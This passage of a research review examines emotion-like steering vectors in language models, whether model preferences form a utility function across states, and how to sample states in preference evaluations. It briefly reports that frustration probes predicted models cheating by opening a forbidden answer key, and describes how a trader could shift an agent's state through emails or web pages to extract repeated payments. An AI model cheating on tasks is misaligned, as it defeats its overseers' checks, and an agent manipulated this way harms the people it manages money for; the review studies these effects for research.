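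It's less clear that the model's preferences changed. Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without steering, the model always gave opposite answers. With the pain vector, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of the prompts. A model that had come to prefer harm should have called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, but the steered model never did. The steering seems to have drawn the model towards the harmful button whichever question it was asked, which looks more like disrupted choice than a changed preference.

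The effect also depends on the strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, while at one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first in the list.

Conversations without steering have had much narrower effects. Tagliabue and colleagues gave the model 140 conversations in which a user insults it, dismisses it or tries to make it doubt itself. Conversations like these activate the pain vector, yet the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 first choices. Deleting treasured photos is an extreme act, so a milder option might have revealed an effect. Still, the large effects of steering don't show what ordinary activity along the same direction will do.

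### Whose state it is

A person's mood is their own, and they can know that a friend is miserable without being miserable themselves. Williams calls this property "mineness" and argues that the emotion vectors appear to lack it. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, but the model uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or a character in a story.

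Berg and Kaiser tested whether it mattered who visited the zones by rewriting the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited them instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 1.08 in OLMo 2 32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model and Maya both appeared in one conversation, steering during the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.80 in the two models tested. But the steering also changed the model's predictions about what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

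The model therefore seems to store the valence mainly as a fact about the zone that anyone who has to choose can use. Similarly, a person may book a hotel after reading an enthusiastic review without being in a good mood.

The pain vector seems more specific to harm directed at the model. Tagliabue and colleagues measured activity along it in 420 short conversations, just before the model's reply. Activity averaged 0.43 standard deviations above each model's average when the user mistreated the model, 0.35 below it in neutral conversations and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering. Activity along the fear vector was higher when the user was suffering. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", activity along the pain vector fell in nearly every model, although the words were almost the same.

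Further tests suggest that the vector may track whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, and the average was still +0.46. The average hardly changed when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented the insults as dialogue between two characters in a book, the gap between mistreatment and the other speaker's suffering shrank to about a fifth of its original size.

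In an ordinary chat, the neural network produces the Assistant persona, which is also the next speaker, so measuring activity there can't show which of the three the vector belongs to. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the question open, partly because they couldn't tell whether the models had fully taken on the characters.

### When a state deserves to be called mood-like

Williams begins with some easily met requirements for states that play the role of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not anything is felt. Such a state must be positive or negative, vary in strength, come and go, and arise in suitable circumstances without anyone asking about it. Emotion vectors meet these requirements, but so would a model's judgement that a story is sad or its representation of a character's feelings. People can likewise judge how bad something is without being upset by it, as a calm chess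 player does in a losing game.

A more demanding requirement is that the state should motivate action. Someone in pain tries to get away from the cause, and may also take a painkiller to reduce the pain itself. Williams found that none of the three main studies, which include Anthropic's and *AI Wellbeing*, had tested whether a model would act to change its own state.

Berg and Kaiser ran such a test on OLMo 2 32B. They steered the model and gave it a tool that would clear an unexplained "adjustment" from its next response. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% at half that strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random vectors. In one conversation, it cleared the adjustment and denied having personal experiences in the same turn.

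The model did not seek out positive states to the same extent. After exposure to strong positive steering, it gave itself more of it in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly above the 10% without that exposure. There may also be a simpler explanation for why the model cleared negative states, which is that it could see the gloomy text it had written under steering and used the tool because the text looked wrong.

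The pain vector produced no such behaviour. In the same kind of test, Tagliabue and colleagues found that OLMo cleared the pain vector on only 2% to 5% of turns, less often than it cleared random vectors. Their Qwen model chose a button described as relieving its pain 56% of the time with steering, compared with 86% without it. A state that a model doesn't act to end lacks one of the main features of pain, although animals that can't escape pain sometimes stop trying, which Tagliabue and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

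Jhaveri and colleagues define *functional welfare* more practically, as the welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. They argue that it makes sense to attribute functional welfare to a model if doing so helps explain and predict what the model does. They propose three tests and apply them to Gemma 3 27B.

Different measures of the model's emotion-related state agree only partly. After rejections, they all moved towards distress, but the worst conversations by one measure were not always the worst by another. When Gemma was given impossible puzzles, another model rated its replies as highly frustrated, but a probe for frustration in Gemma's activations showed no significant change. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that they are probably measuring a family of related states rather than a single one.

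Probes for frustration and desperation predicted rule-breaking in a different setting, such as opening a forbidden answer key. An increase of one standard deviation in either would raise a 50% chance of misbehaviour to about 57%. But steering towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, and steering with a random vector lowered it by the same amount. The steering was weak, so this is only modest evidence that the emotion-related activity doesn't cause the behaviour.

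The third concerns training meant to make a model less frustrated, which might only teach it to write more calmly. To check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions identical conversations, all written by the untrained one. The trained versions had lower readings on both probes and broke rules less often, so the training had changed more than their tone. But most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the training did not mainly change how the model reacts to rejection.

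By this practical standard, we can reasonably call Gemma frustrated while a user is rejecting its answers, because the description helps predict what it writes and when it will cheat. If the state is a mood, unrelated preferences should change too, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not test this.

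## Whether a model with shifting preferences has a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome one number, but a language model may rank the same outcomes differently under a persona prompt, in a Reddit post or with a steering vector added. These changes alone don't rule out a utility function, because the ranking may change according to a rule. Researchers disagree about whether such a rule exists and, if it does, what it is.

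### Four readings of the same shifts

Suppose a model usually prefers A to B in a neutral chat and B to A after an anxious text. At least four explanations fit this pattern, and they make different predictions.

| Reading | Why the choice changed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy function | A and B are close in value, and chance tipped the balance | Utilities fitted in one state predict choices equally well in every other state |
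| One state-dependent function, *u*(outcome, state) | Anxiety changes the utilities by a regular rule | Anyone who knows how anxious the model is can predict its choices in states that nobody has tested |
| Separate functions | Each persona or setting has its own preferences | Choices are consistent within a setting but say little about a new one |
| Constructed answers | The model worked out an answer to suit the question | Answers depend on how the experimenter asks, even in the same state, and may affect nothing else the model does |

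Mazeika and colleagues are the main defenders of the view that a model has a single, noisy utility function, and they treat the inconsistencies left over after fitting as chance. Their best argument is that a single list of utilities predicts most of a capable model's choices that weren't used in the fitting, and that these predictions improve as models become more capable. They conclude that models do more than repeat opinions from their training text. The broad order of outcomes is also much the same in different task settings, which supports their view.

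Economists who treat mood as an input to the utility function hold the state-dependent view about people. Tak and colleagues come close to holding it about language models when they describe an emotional model as having a shifted utility function. The best argument for this view is that the harder they steered their model towards fear, the more averse it became to risk and loss. One would expect this if the strength of the fear were an input to a single function.

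Trhlik and colleagues favour a separate utility function for each context, and describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". They argue that a model learns from text written by groups with very different values, and cite evidence that later training mostly changes the style of its answers and leaves those values in place. A request for a Reddit post may therefore bring out the values of people who write on Reddit.

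The idea of constructed answers comes from research on people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the people whose judgments developers use to train models, summarises this research. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher number when they rate the two. Slovic later argued that people build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than carrying a complete ranking in their heads.

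An answer built on the spot can still express a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes such answers from *non-attitudes*, where the person has no preference and answers because someone asked, and from answers that vary with the wording or the order of the options. All three can produce the same unstable data.

### Whether the inconsistency is noise

Researchers can test whether a model has one noisy utility function without changing the model's state. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each option has one score and equal noise affects all of them, the model must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A scores further above C than B does.

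*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this rule on seven open models. The models compared pairs from four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Nearly all of them broke the rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

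The test is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it looks, because their Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own noise level. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a noise level of 3 for A and 0.1 for the others. The model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C almost always, and A beats C only 63% of the time. These predictions break the rule even though the means form a single ranking. But no choice of noise levels can produce a true cycle, so the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is still a problem for any single ranking.

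Chawla and colleagues suggest that the model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself, and they call such a model a "parliament of thoughts". The idea goes back to the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

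Their statistical version first draws a ranking *k* with probability π*k*, then chooses by that ranking's scores *θ*:

P(A over B) = *α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / (1 + *e*^−(*θ*A − *θ*B))

where *α* is the chance that the model picks at random. To guard against overfitting, Chawla and colleagues tested it on pairs that they had left out. The mixture predicted these as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives.

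One ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, where it had practically all the weight. Gemma 4 31B needed only one on every task except jokes. Models also needed several rankings for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. A city has only one population, so these rankings can't reflect competing values. Chawla and colleagues call them structured confusion, and acknowledge that they have no independent evidence of what any of the rankings represent.

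Their results therefore count against a single noisy utility function, at least for some models and tasks, but don't show which of the other readings is right. They did not vary the model's state on purpose. But a model that reasons before it answers writes different reasoning each time, so its state may differ slightly from one choice to the next.

### Answers that depend on the question

More direct evidence for constructed answers comes from asking about the same thing in two ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models read a description of a user's preferences and put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models estimated the most the user would pay for one item. For others, they were given two items with their prices and estimated how much one price would have to change to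 make the user indifferent between them.

The model's answers should be consistent with each other. If the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $220 for another, and both cost $200, the price of the second would have to fall by $80 to make them equally good deals. Ford and colleagues let each item have any value and looked for the set of values that best matched a model's average answers. Large disagreements remained, especially between answers about the most the user would pay and answers about how far a price would have to fall. Asking more often would not remove these disagreements, because they are differences between averages.

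The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is weak evidence about their own. A consistent ranking also doesn't guarantee consistent dollar amounts, as Ford and colleagues point out. Most people who are sure they prefer one flat to another would struggle to say by how many dollars.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a consistent ranking might influence only the answers that researchers used to find it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities in the usual way for four kinds of outcome: lives saved among different religions, lives saved among different nationalities, lives saved among different animal species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices.

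The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that prompting could affect the quality of the writing at all.

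| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Promise of a high-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise to fund something harmful, against no promise | 40.5% |

The promise of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models weren't already writing as well as they could, since an appeal for effort improved the texts. They didn't simply ignore promises either, because harmful ones made the writing worse. (The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that effect may come from safety training.)

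Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. That seems right as a warning, but the experiment can't rule out such goals. Saving lives is good in any country, so even the low-ranked outcomes were often worth working for. A surgeon who would rather save a friend than a stranger may operate just as carefully on both. The model may also have treated the sponsor as part of a fictional exercise.

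A utility function can describe a model's choices very well even if the model doesn't pursue it. Readers who hear that a model "has" a utility function may assume that the model pursues it, but the fitted utilities are evidence only that the function describes the model's choices.

### How a utility function can fit everything

A more basic objection is that saying something has a utility function may rule nothing out. A rock maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that almost anything counts as a utility maximiser in this trivial sense, and that being directed at goals is a more useful idea. In *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion of his argument on LessWrong, one commenter looks for a restriction that would give the claim content and finds none:

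- Requiring a simple function would exclude people, whose values are complicated.
- Requiring it to depend only on the present state of the world would also exclude people, who would prevent past suffering if they could.
- Requiring one that people can understand would exclude a system with very alien values.

A state-dependent utility function is especially open to the objection that no possible choice could contradict it. A language model's state includes every word in its context, and two conversations are almost never identical. If any difference may count as a new state, each choice can have its own utility function. A model that picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A would then have been in three different states and chosen what it preferred in each.

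*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures how restrictive an economic theory is by testing how well it fits random sets of imaginary choices, generated subject only to mild conditions such as people preferring more money to less. If a theory fits nearly all of these sets, it isn't restrictive, and its fit to real choices is weak evidence for it. A utility function with unlimited states would fit every set.

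Adding the state can't make a theory more restrictive. An ordinary utility function is a state-dependent one in which the state makes no difference. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the restrictiveness measure of Fudenberg and colleagues and finds that when one theory contains another in this way, the form of the more general theory never counts as more restrictive. The state-dependent function will also fit the data at least as well as the ordinary one whether or not the state matters, so a better fit is no evidence for it.

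### A test that the claim could fail

The claim regains its content if a researcher limits the state to a few variables and predicts choices in states that played no part in the fitting. In the simplest version,

*u*(*x*, *s*) = *a*(*x*) + *s* × *b*(*x*)

where *s* is one number, such as how sad the preceding text is, *a*(*x*) is the utility of outcome *x* when *s* is zero, and *b*(*x*) is how much sadness changes it. The test would go like this:

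1. Choose the state variable and measure it without looking at the model's choices. Human readers could rate the text, for instance, or the researcher could use the strength of steering.
2. Fit *a* and *b* to the choices in some of the states.
3. Predict the choices in the remaining states.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a single function fitted to all the earlier states together, and with those of separate functions. Since separate functions imply nothing about a new state, the researcher can borrow the one from the most similar state.

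In the earlier example of pooling, the model chose A 80% of the time after a neutral text and 39% after a sad story. The gap between the utilities of A and B fell from 0.6 to −0.2. If the neutral text has a sadness of 0 and the sad story has a sadness of 1, the formula predicts a gap of −0.6 after a story with a sadness of 1.5. With the same noise as before, the model should then choose A 20% of the time. The single function predicts about 60%, as in every other state, and reusing the utilities from the sad story predicts 39%. An experimenter could easily tell these predictions apart. At a sadness of 0.5, however, the formula also predicts about 60%, so a test halfway between the known states could not distinguish it from the single function.

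The state variable should also have the same effect whatever caused the state. If a story about a dog's death and a story about a lost job are equally sad, the model should choose the same way after either. If it doesn't, the researcher can add a second variable, but each added variable weakens the claim. With 50 outcomes, one of them fixed at zero, a single function has 49 utilities to fit. The formula above has 98 numbers to fit, and separate functions for five settings have 245. Each further variable adds another 49, so with four variables the state-dependent function has as many free numbers as the separate functions and can fit the five settings just as closely.

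The closest work to this test so far is the probe that Gilg and colleagues trained under one persona and tried on others. Its weights were fixed in advance, so its predictions could have failed. But it used a long list of activations instead of a few state variables, and its predictions were only moderately accurate. Trhlik and colleagues have published all their models' choices, so anyone could fit four of their settings and try to predict the fifth. Five settings are too few to support more than one or two state variables.

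A researcher can check whether answers are constructed in response to the question by changing how the question is asked. Asking for choices in one session and prices in another, in the same state, should give the same utilities. If the utilities differ more between the two kinds of question than between states, the form of the question matters more than the state.

### Trading against a changing state

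Economists have a practical argument for consistent preferences: someone can take money from an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Buchanan and Foster make this point about models that manage people's money. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the other party to a trade can lead it through all three swaps and charge for each one, and the person who delegated the decision pays.

A model can lose money like this even if its preferences would pass a test of transitivity in each state. Suppose it prefers A when calm and B when anxious, and starts out with B. A trader calms it with a friendly message, and it pays 1 to swap B for A. The trader then makes it anxious with an alarming message, and it pays 1 to swap A for B. It now has B again but is 2 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

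The trader may be able to charge far more. If the model values A at 3 more than B when calm, and B at 2 more than A when anxious, it will pay almost 5 per cycle. Controlling a model's state is also much easier than controlling a person's mood. Anyone who can put text in front of the model, in an email or on a web page, can try. A person would probably become suspicious by the third cycle. A model that can see its earlier trades might too, but if each trade takes place in a new conversation, it has no record of them unless the software keeps one.

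The opening post of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests that arguments like this describe a real pressure towards consistent preferences, which grows as agents become more capable. More capable models have indeed shown fewer preference cycles. But their preferences are not obviously steadier across states, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task setting of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested.

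A defender of state-dependent preferences can reply that the swaps may be reasonable. A tenant with room for only one appliance might pay $1 every autumn to swap a fan for a heater and $1 every spring to swap back. After ten years the tenant would have spent $20 and own the same fan. Nobody would have cheated them, because they would have had a warm flat every winter and a cool one every summer. If the model gets more out of A while calm and more out of B while anxious, it too may be buying something with each payment.

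This reply only works if the model benefits from the item while the state lasts. If it would pay just as much for a swap that takes effect after the state has changed, it is more like the hungry shopper buying next week's food. A model with sensible state-dependent preferences should also be willing to give something up to stop a trader from changing its state, just as a tenant whose landlord turned the heating off and on to sell heaters would have reason to pay for a lock on the controls.

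### Which state to trust

People also have opinions about which of their moods should guide their decisions. Someone who knows that they write rude emails when angry may save a draft and read it again in the morning. Their preferences change with their anger, but even while angry, they think their calm preferences should decide. A model that gave its calm preferences priority even while anxious could refuse the anxious swap. In the example, it would pay 1 for A while calm and then keep it, so the trader would make 1 instead of 20.

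One way to express such a view is to give each state a weight and add up the utilities:

U(*x*) = *w* × *u*(*x*, calm) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(*x*, anxious)

With the values above, A ranks higher if the weight on the calm state, *w*, is above 0.4, because 3*w* is then more than 2(1 − *w*). A commenter in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests a similar approach for people with inconsistent preferences, in which we treat such a person as a group of smaller agents and combine their preferences as we would those of several people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi may justify this.

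The weights are hard to determine because choices within each state don't fix the scale of the utilities. Those choices can't show that a gap of 3 when calm is larger than a gap of 2 when anxious. We also can't just trust the preference that changes least. Another commenter loves their children and likes chocolate, but is upset with the children more often than they are tired of chocolate. Their preference for chocolate is steadier, but the children still matter more to them. An observer can learn this only from the person's own view across their states.

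An experiment could check whether a model has such a view:

1. Find two states in which the model reliably makes different choices, such as after a calm conversation and after an anxious one.
2. In each state, and in a neutral one, describe both conversations and ask which of them should decide a later question. Don't reveal the options yet, or the model may simply pick the state that favours what it wants now.
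3. Reveal the options, and let the model pay a small amount to have the decision made in the state it named.
4. Repeat this with many pairs of options and in new conversations.

If the model has a settled view about which state's choices to trust, it will name the same state in every context and pay to follow that state's choices. If it trusts calm choices when calm and anxious choices when anxious, it has no such view. Naming the calm state every time would be weak evidence of a settled view, because the training text is full of advice not to make decisions when upset. The experimenter should also include states that such advice doesn't cover, such as writing a news article and writing a school essay. The payments matter because, as Zhou and Ackerman found, what a model says it prefers may not affect what it does.

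### People's preferences also vary

It would be unfair to require models' preferences to be more stable than people's. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) reviews the evidence on people's attitudes to risk and concludes that they are moderately stable, but not stable enough to support the standard economic assumption that they never change. They shift with age, after economic crises and natural disasters, and temporarily with emotion and stress.

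Measurement is part of the problem. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Self-reported willingness to take risks had a reliability of 0.61, meaning that about 61% of the variation between people was not random error. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, had a reliability of only 0.25. Different measures also agreed poorly. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) had found evidence of a general and stable factor across 39 measures. Both findings can be right if the common factor is real but any single task measures it badly.

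Most experiments on models' attitudes to risk have them choose between lotteries, the kind of task that is least reliable in people. A model whose choices change may therefore be no more erratic than a person, although experimenters can ask a model thousands of times and average out much of the error.

When two measurements of a preference disagree, it's hard to tell whether the preference changed or the method did. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* argues that researchers can't test either possibility on its own, because testing one requires an assumption about the other. With a model, they can at least repeat exactly the same question in both contexts. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the earlier text may change how the model interprets the question.

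Schildberg-Hörisch proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution, with a fairly stable average and some systematic variation around it. The idea comes from personality psychology. In *The shape of emotion regulation*, Blanke et al. (2020) credit an influential version to Fleeson in 2001. An extravert, for example, is outgoing more often than other people are, but is still quieter at a funeral than at a party. On this account, stability means that people keep roughly the same order relative to each other while everyone's behaviour changes.

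Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the same account to language models in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They gave agents identical personality prompts in four settings, including a dispute over a refund and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. Agents told to be agreeable reached a deal in 20% of the disputes and 90% of the artwork tasks, compared with 0% and 70% for agents told to be disagreeable. The setting made more difference than the personality, but agreeable agents reached more deals in both settings. The effect of extraversion reversed between settings. Extraverted agents agreed more often than introverted ones about the artworks (80% against 40%) but less often in the disputes (10% against 20%). All these rates are multiples of 10%, so each may rest on only about ten conversations, and the reversal could be chance.

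Han and colleagues suggest that such variation may be flexible adaptation, as in people, rather than inconsistency. That is possible, but any variation could be called adaptation. The distribution is informative only if it helps predict something, such as which of two models will take more risks in a new setting. The evidence on risk is discouraging. Buchanan and Foster compared Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 on three wordings of the same choices, and a different model was the most risk averse under each wording.

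A person's average covers the states that make up their life, but a model has no such natural set. Its states depend on what people ask it to do, so a tutoring service and a trading firm would find different averages for the same model.

### What utility functions can still describe

Models' broad rankings stay the same across contexts. Models have put nuclear war near the bottom in every task setting tested so far, and a mood or a change of genre seems unlikely to move it above winning a small sum of money. A persona that enjoys cruelty might rank it higher than the money, so the claim applies to the ordinary Assistant and not to every character a model can play.

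Fitted utilities also still work within a single state. In a fixed setting, they predict more than 90% of many models' unseen choices, so they usefully summarize what those models will pick when asked in the same way. They are much less informative about how hard a model will work for an outcome. Whether one function can also predict choices across states is an open question that the test above could answer.

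A model does not have a single exchange rate between outcomes that holds across contexts. Buchanan and Foster find that a model's ordering of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. An exchange rate depends on that strength, so it can change several-fold while the ranking barely changes. A statement such as "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" is therefore incomplete without the setting in which researchers measured the rate.

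## How to sample states when evaluating preferences

A researcher who questions a model in only one state learns little about its preferences in other states. To describe the model more generally, the researcher needs a sample of states, just as a pollster needs a sample of voters. The work has eight steps:

1. Decide which states the conclusion should cover.
2. List the ways in which those states differ, such as emotional tone, persona and task.
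3. Draw states at random from real use to measure typical behaviour, and search separately for states that produce extreme behaviour.
4. In every state, vary the order of the options and the wording of the question.
5. Add control states.
6. Run a small pilot to find out how many states and repeats the full study needs.
7. Check whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wants.
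8. Report how much the results vary between states, as well as the average.

### Which states the claim covers

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Evaluations of preferences need the same distinction. Finding that a model prefers A in five states does not establish that it prefers A when people use it for writing, because those five may represent the wider population of writing states badly.

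The choice of population can matter more than anything the researcher does afterwards. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU with several versions of the instructions. With four versions, the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. A fifth version didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Including that version and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded it because the answer format was supposed to stay the same.

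Which states a researcher should sample depends on what the study is about. For example, a prompt telling the model to despise its user belongs in a study of misuse, but probably not in one of ordinary tutoring. It's best to write down the rule for including states before seeing any results, or the researcher may be tempted to drop states that give inconvenient results.

### Drawing the states

The experiments on mood, personas, tasks and conversations suggest at least five dimensions to vary.

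| Dimension | States to include | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | A story about a dog's death, a story about a wedding | A neutral story of the same length |
| Persona | A cautious accountant, a ruthless negotiator | "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Task | A news article, a Reddit post, a tutoring session | The same options with no task, which is also a setting |
| Who is asking | A student, a company, a safety researcher | The same question with no asker described |
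| Length of conversation | After 1, 10 and 50 turns | Meaningless text of the same length |

Five dimensions with four versions each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test. A random sample of 60 would include each version about 15 times. That is enough to estimate roughly how much each dimension matters on average, but not to estimate the effect of a particular combination, such as a sad accountant writing a news article.

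Such combinations don't show what is typical, because people don't use models in all 1,024 ways equally often. To learn what is typical, the researcher needs real conversations, which developers already have and outsiders can find in public collections. The researcher can stop each conversation at a random point, copy it, and ask the copy the question. An unexpected question about gambles in the middle of a coding session may seem like a test, so it is better to use choices that could come up there, such as which of two tasks to do next.

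Every state should appear with both orders of the options and several wordings. If a sad story always came with the gamble listed first, its effect would be mixed up with the model's tendency to choose the first option. Wording can also matter a great deal. *GYROval* (2026) cites Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that 15 of 25 tasks had pairs of paraphrases where models that ranked higher with one wording tended to rank lower with the other.

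In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose how many wordings to test. They run a cheap model on 100 versions of a prompt, then find the smallest random subset whose average is very likely to be within one percentage point of the average for all 100. They apply the same condition to the variance. The number estimated with the small Llama 3.1 8B was also large enough for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

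This shortcut is riskier for states than for wordings. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive to the task setting, so researchers who pilot on it could sample far too few states for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pilot should use the model being studied.

### Controls

Emotional text can change a model's answers simply by adding a paragraph, as the neutral texts in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment did. Several controls help to narrow down the cause:

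- **Neutral text of equal length.** The effect of sadness is the difference between the sad story and a similar story without the sadness.
- **Several irrelevant texts**, such as a recipe and a software bug report. The differences between them show how much the choices move when the text changes for no important reason.
- **A check that the induction worked.** Human readers can rate the text, or a separate copy of the model can. If nobody recognises the story as sad, the absence of an effect reveals nothing about sadness.
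- **Random directions**, when the researcher steers the model. Adding any vector of the same size may disturb its choices, so a fear vector should have a clearly different effect from random ones.

### How many states and how many repeats

Suppose each question gives one noisy reading of an option's utility, measured against a reference option whose utility is fixed at zero. (With forced choices, the researcher would get each reading by fitting a Thurstonian model to a batch of answers.) A reading has three parts:

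reading = option's mean + shift in this state + noise in this repeat

The shift stays the same whenever the researcher asks about that option in that state, while the noise changes each time. Let σstate be the standard deviation of the shifts across states, and σrepeat that of the noise. If the researcher draws *n* random states and takes *r* readings in each, the variance of the overall average is

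σ²state/*n* + σ²repeat/(*n* × *r*)

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error in the estimate. More repeats reduce only the second term. The table shows three ways to use 200 model calls when σstate is 0.6 and σrepeat is 1.0.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state, 200 repeats | √(0.36 + 1/200) | 0.60 |
| 20 states, 10 repeats each | √(0.36/20 + 1/200) | 0.15 |
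| 200 states, 1 repeat each | √(0.36/200 + 1/200) | 0.08 |

With one state, even a million repeats would leave the standard error at 0.60. Reading the answer probabilities directly, as Buchanan and Foster did with open-weight models, removes the repeat noise, but the standard error would still be 0.60.

A researcher who overlooks the first term will be far too confident. With one state and 200 repeats, the standard error calculated from noise alone is 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.14. That interval would contain the true mean only about 18% of the time. Ten times as many repeats would narrow the interval to ±0.04 and reduce that figure to 6%.

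Messing found a milder version of the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The study replaced the voters with one judge model, using one wording of its instructions. As the sample grew to 2,000 matches, the share of 95% intervals that contained the right value fell to 78%, because each interval narrowed around the average for that one setup.

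Pooling can cause a similar mistake when there are many states. If 20 states are each read 10 times, treating the 200 readings as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.15. Readings from the same state form a *cluster*, a group of related observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to allow for clusters in tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The simplest correction for states is to average the readings within each state and analyse the 20 averages.

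To compare two models, the researcher should use the same states for both and analyse the difference in each state. Some states will make both models like an option more or less, and that shared effect cancels out in the difference. If the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with sampling separate states for each model.

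### Planning from a pilot

The researcher doesn't know σstate and σrepeat in advance but can estimate them using *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. The first stage, a G-study, measures how much each source of variation contributes. The second, a D-study, uses those figures to predict the error of other designs.

In a pilot with 10 repeats per state, for instance, the averages for different states might have a variance of 0.46. Repeat noise accounts for 1.0/10 = 0.10 of that, so σ²state is about 0.36 and σstate about 0.6.

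A pilot is necessary because the sources of variation differ between measurements. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeat sampling explained 11% and 34%, respectively. A researcher who used the originality figures to plan a study of the number of ideas would use too many prompts and too few repeat samples.

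The same method shows why wording should vary along with the state. If different wordings shift an option's utility with a standard deviation of 0.3, using one wording in all 20 states raises the standard error from 0.15 to √(0.023 + 0.09), or about 0.34. Spreading five wordings evenly over the states lowers the standard error to about 0.20.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the theory to comparisons between AI systems. Its *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the results that comes from real differences between the systems. Suppose several models' true means for an option have a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. If each model is tested in one random state of its own, the error variance is 0.365 and the coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.365), or 0.41, so most of the variance in the results is error. With 20 states and 10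 repeats each, the coefficient is 0.92.

### What the extra states cost

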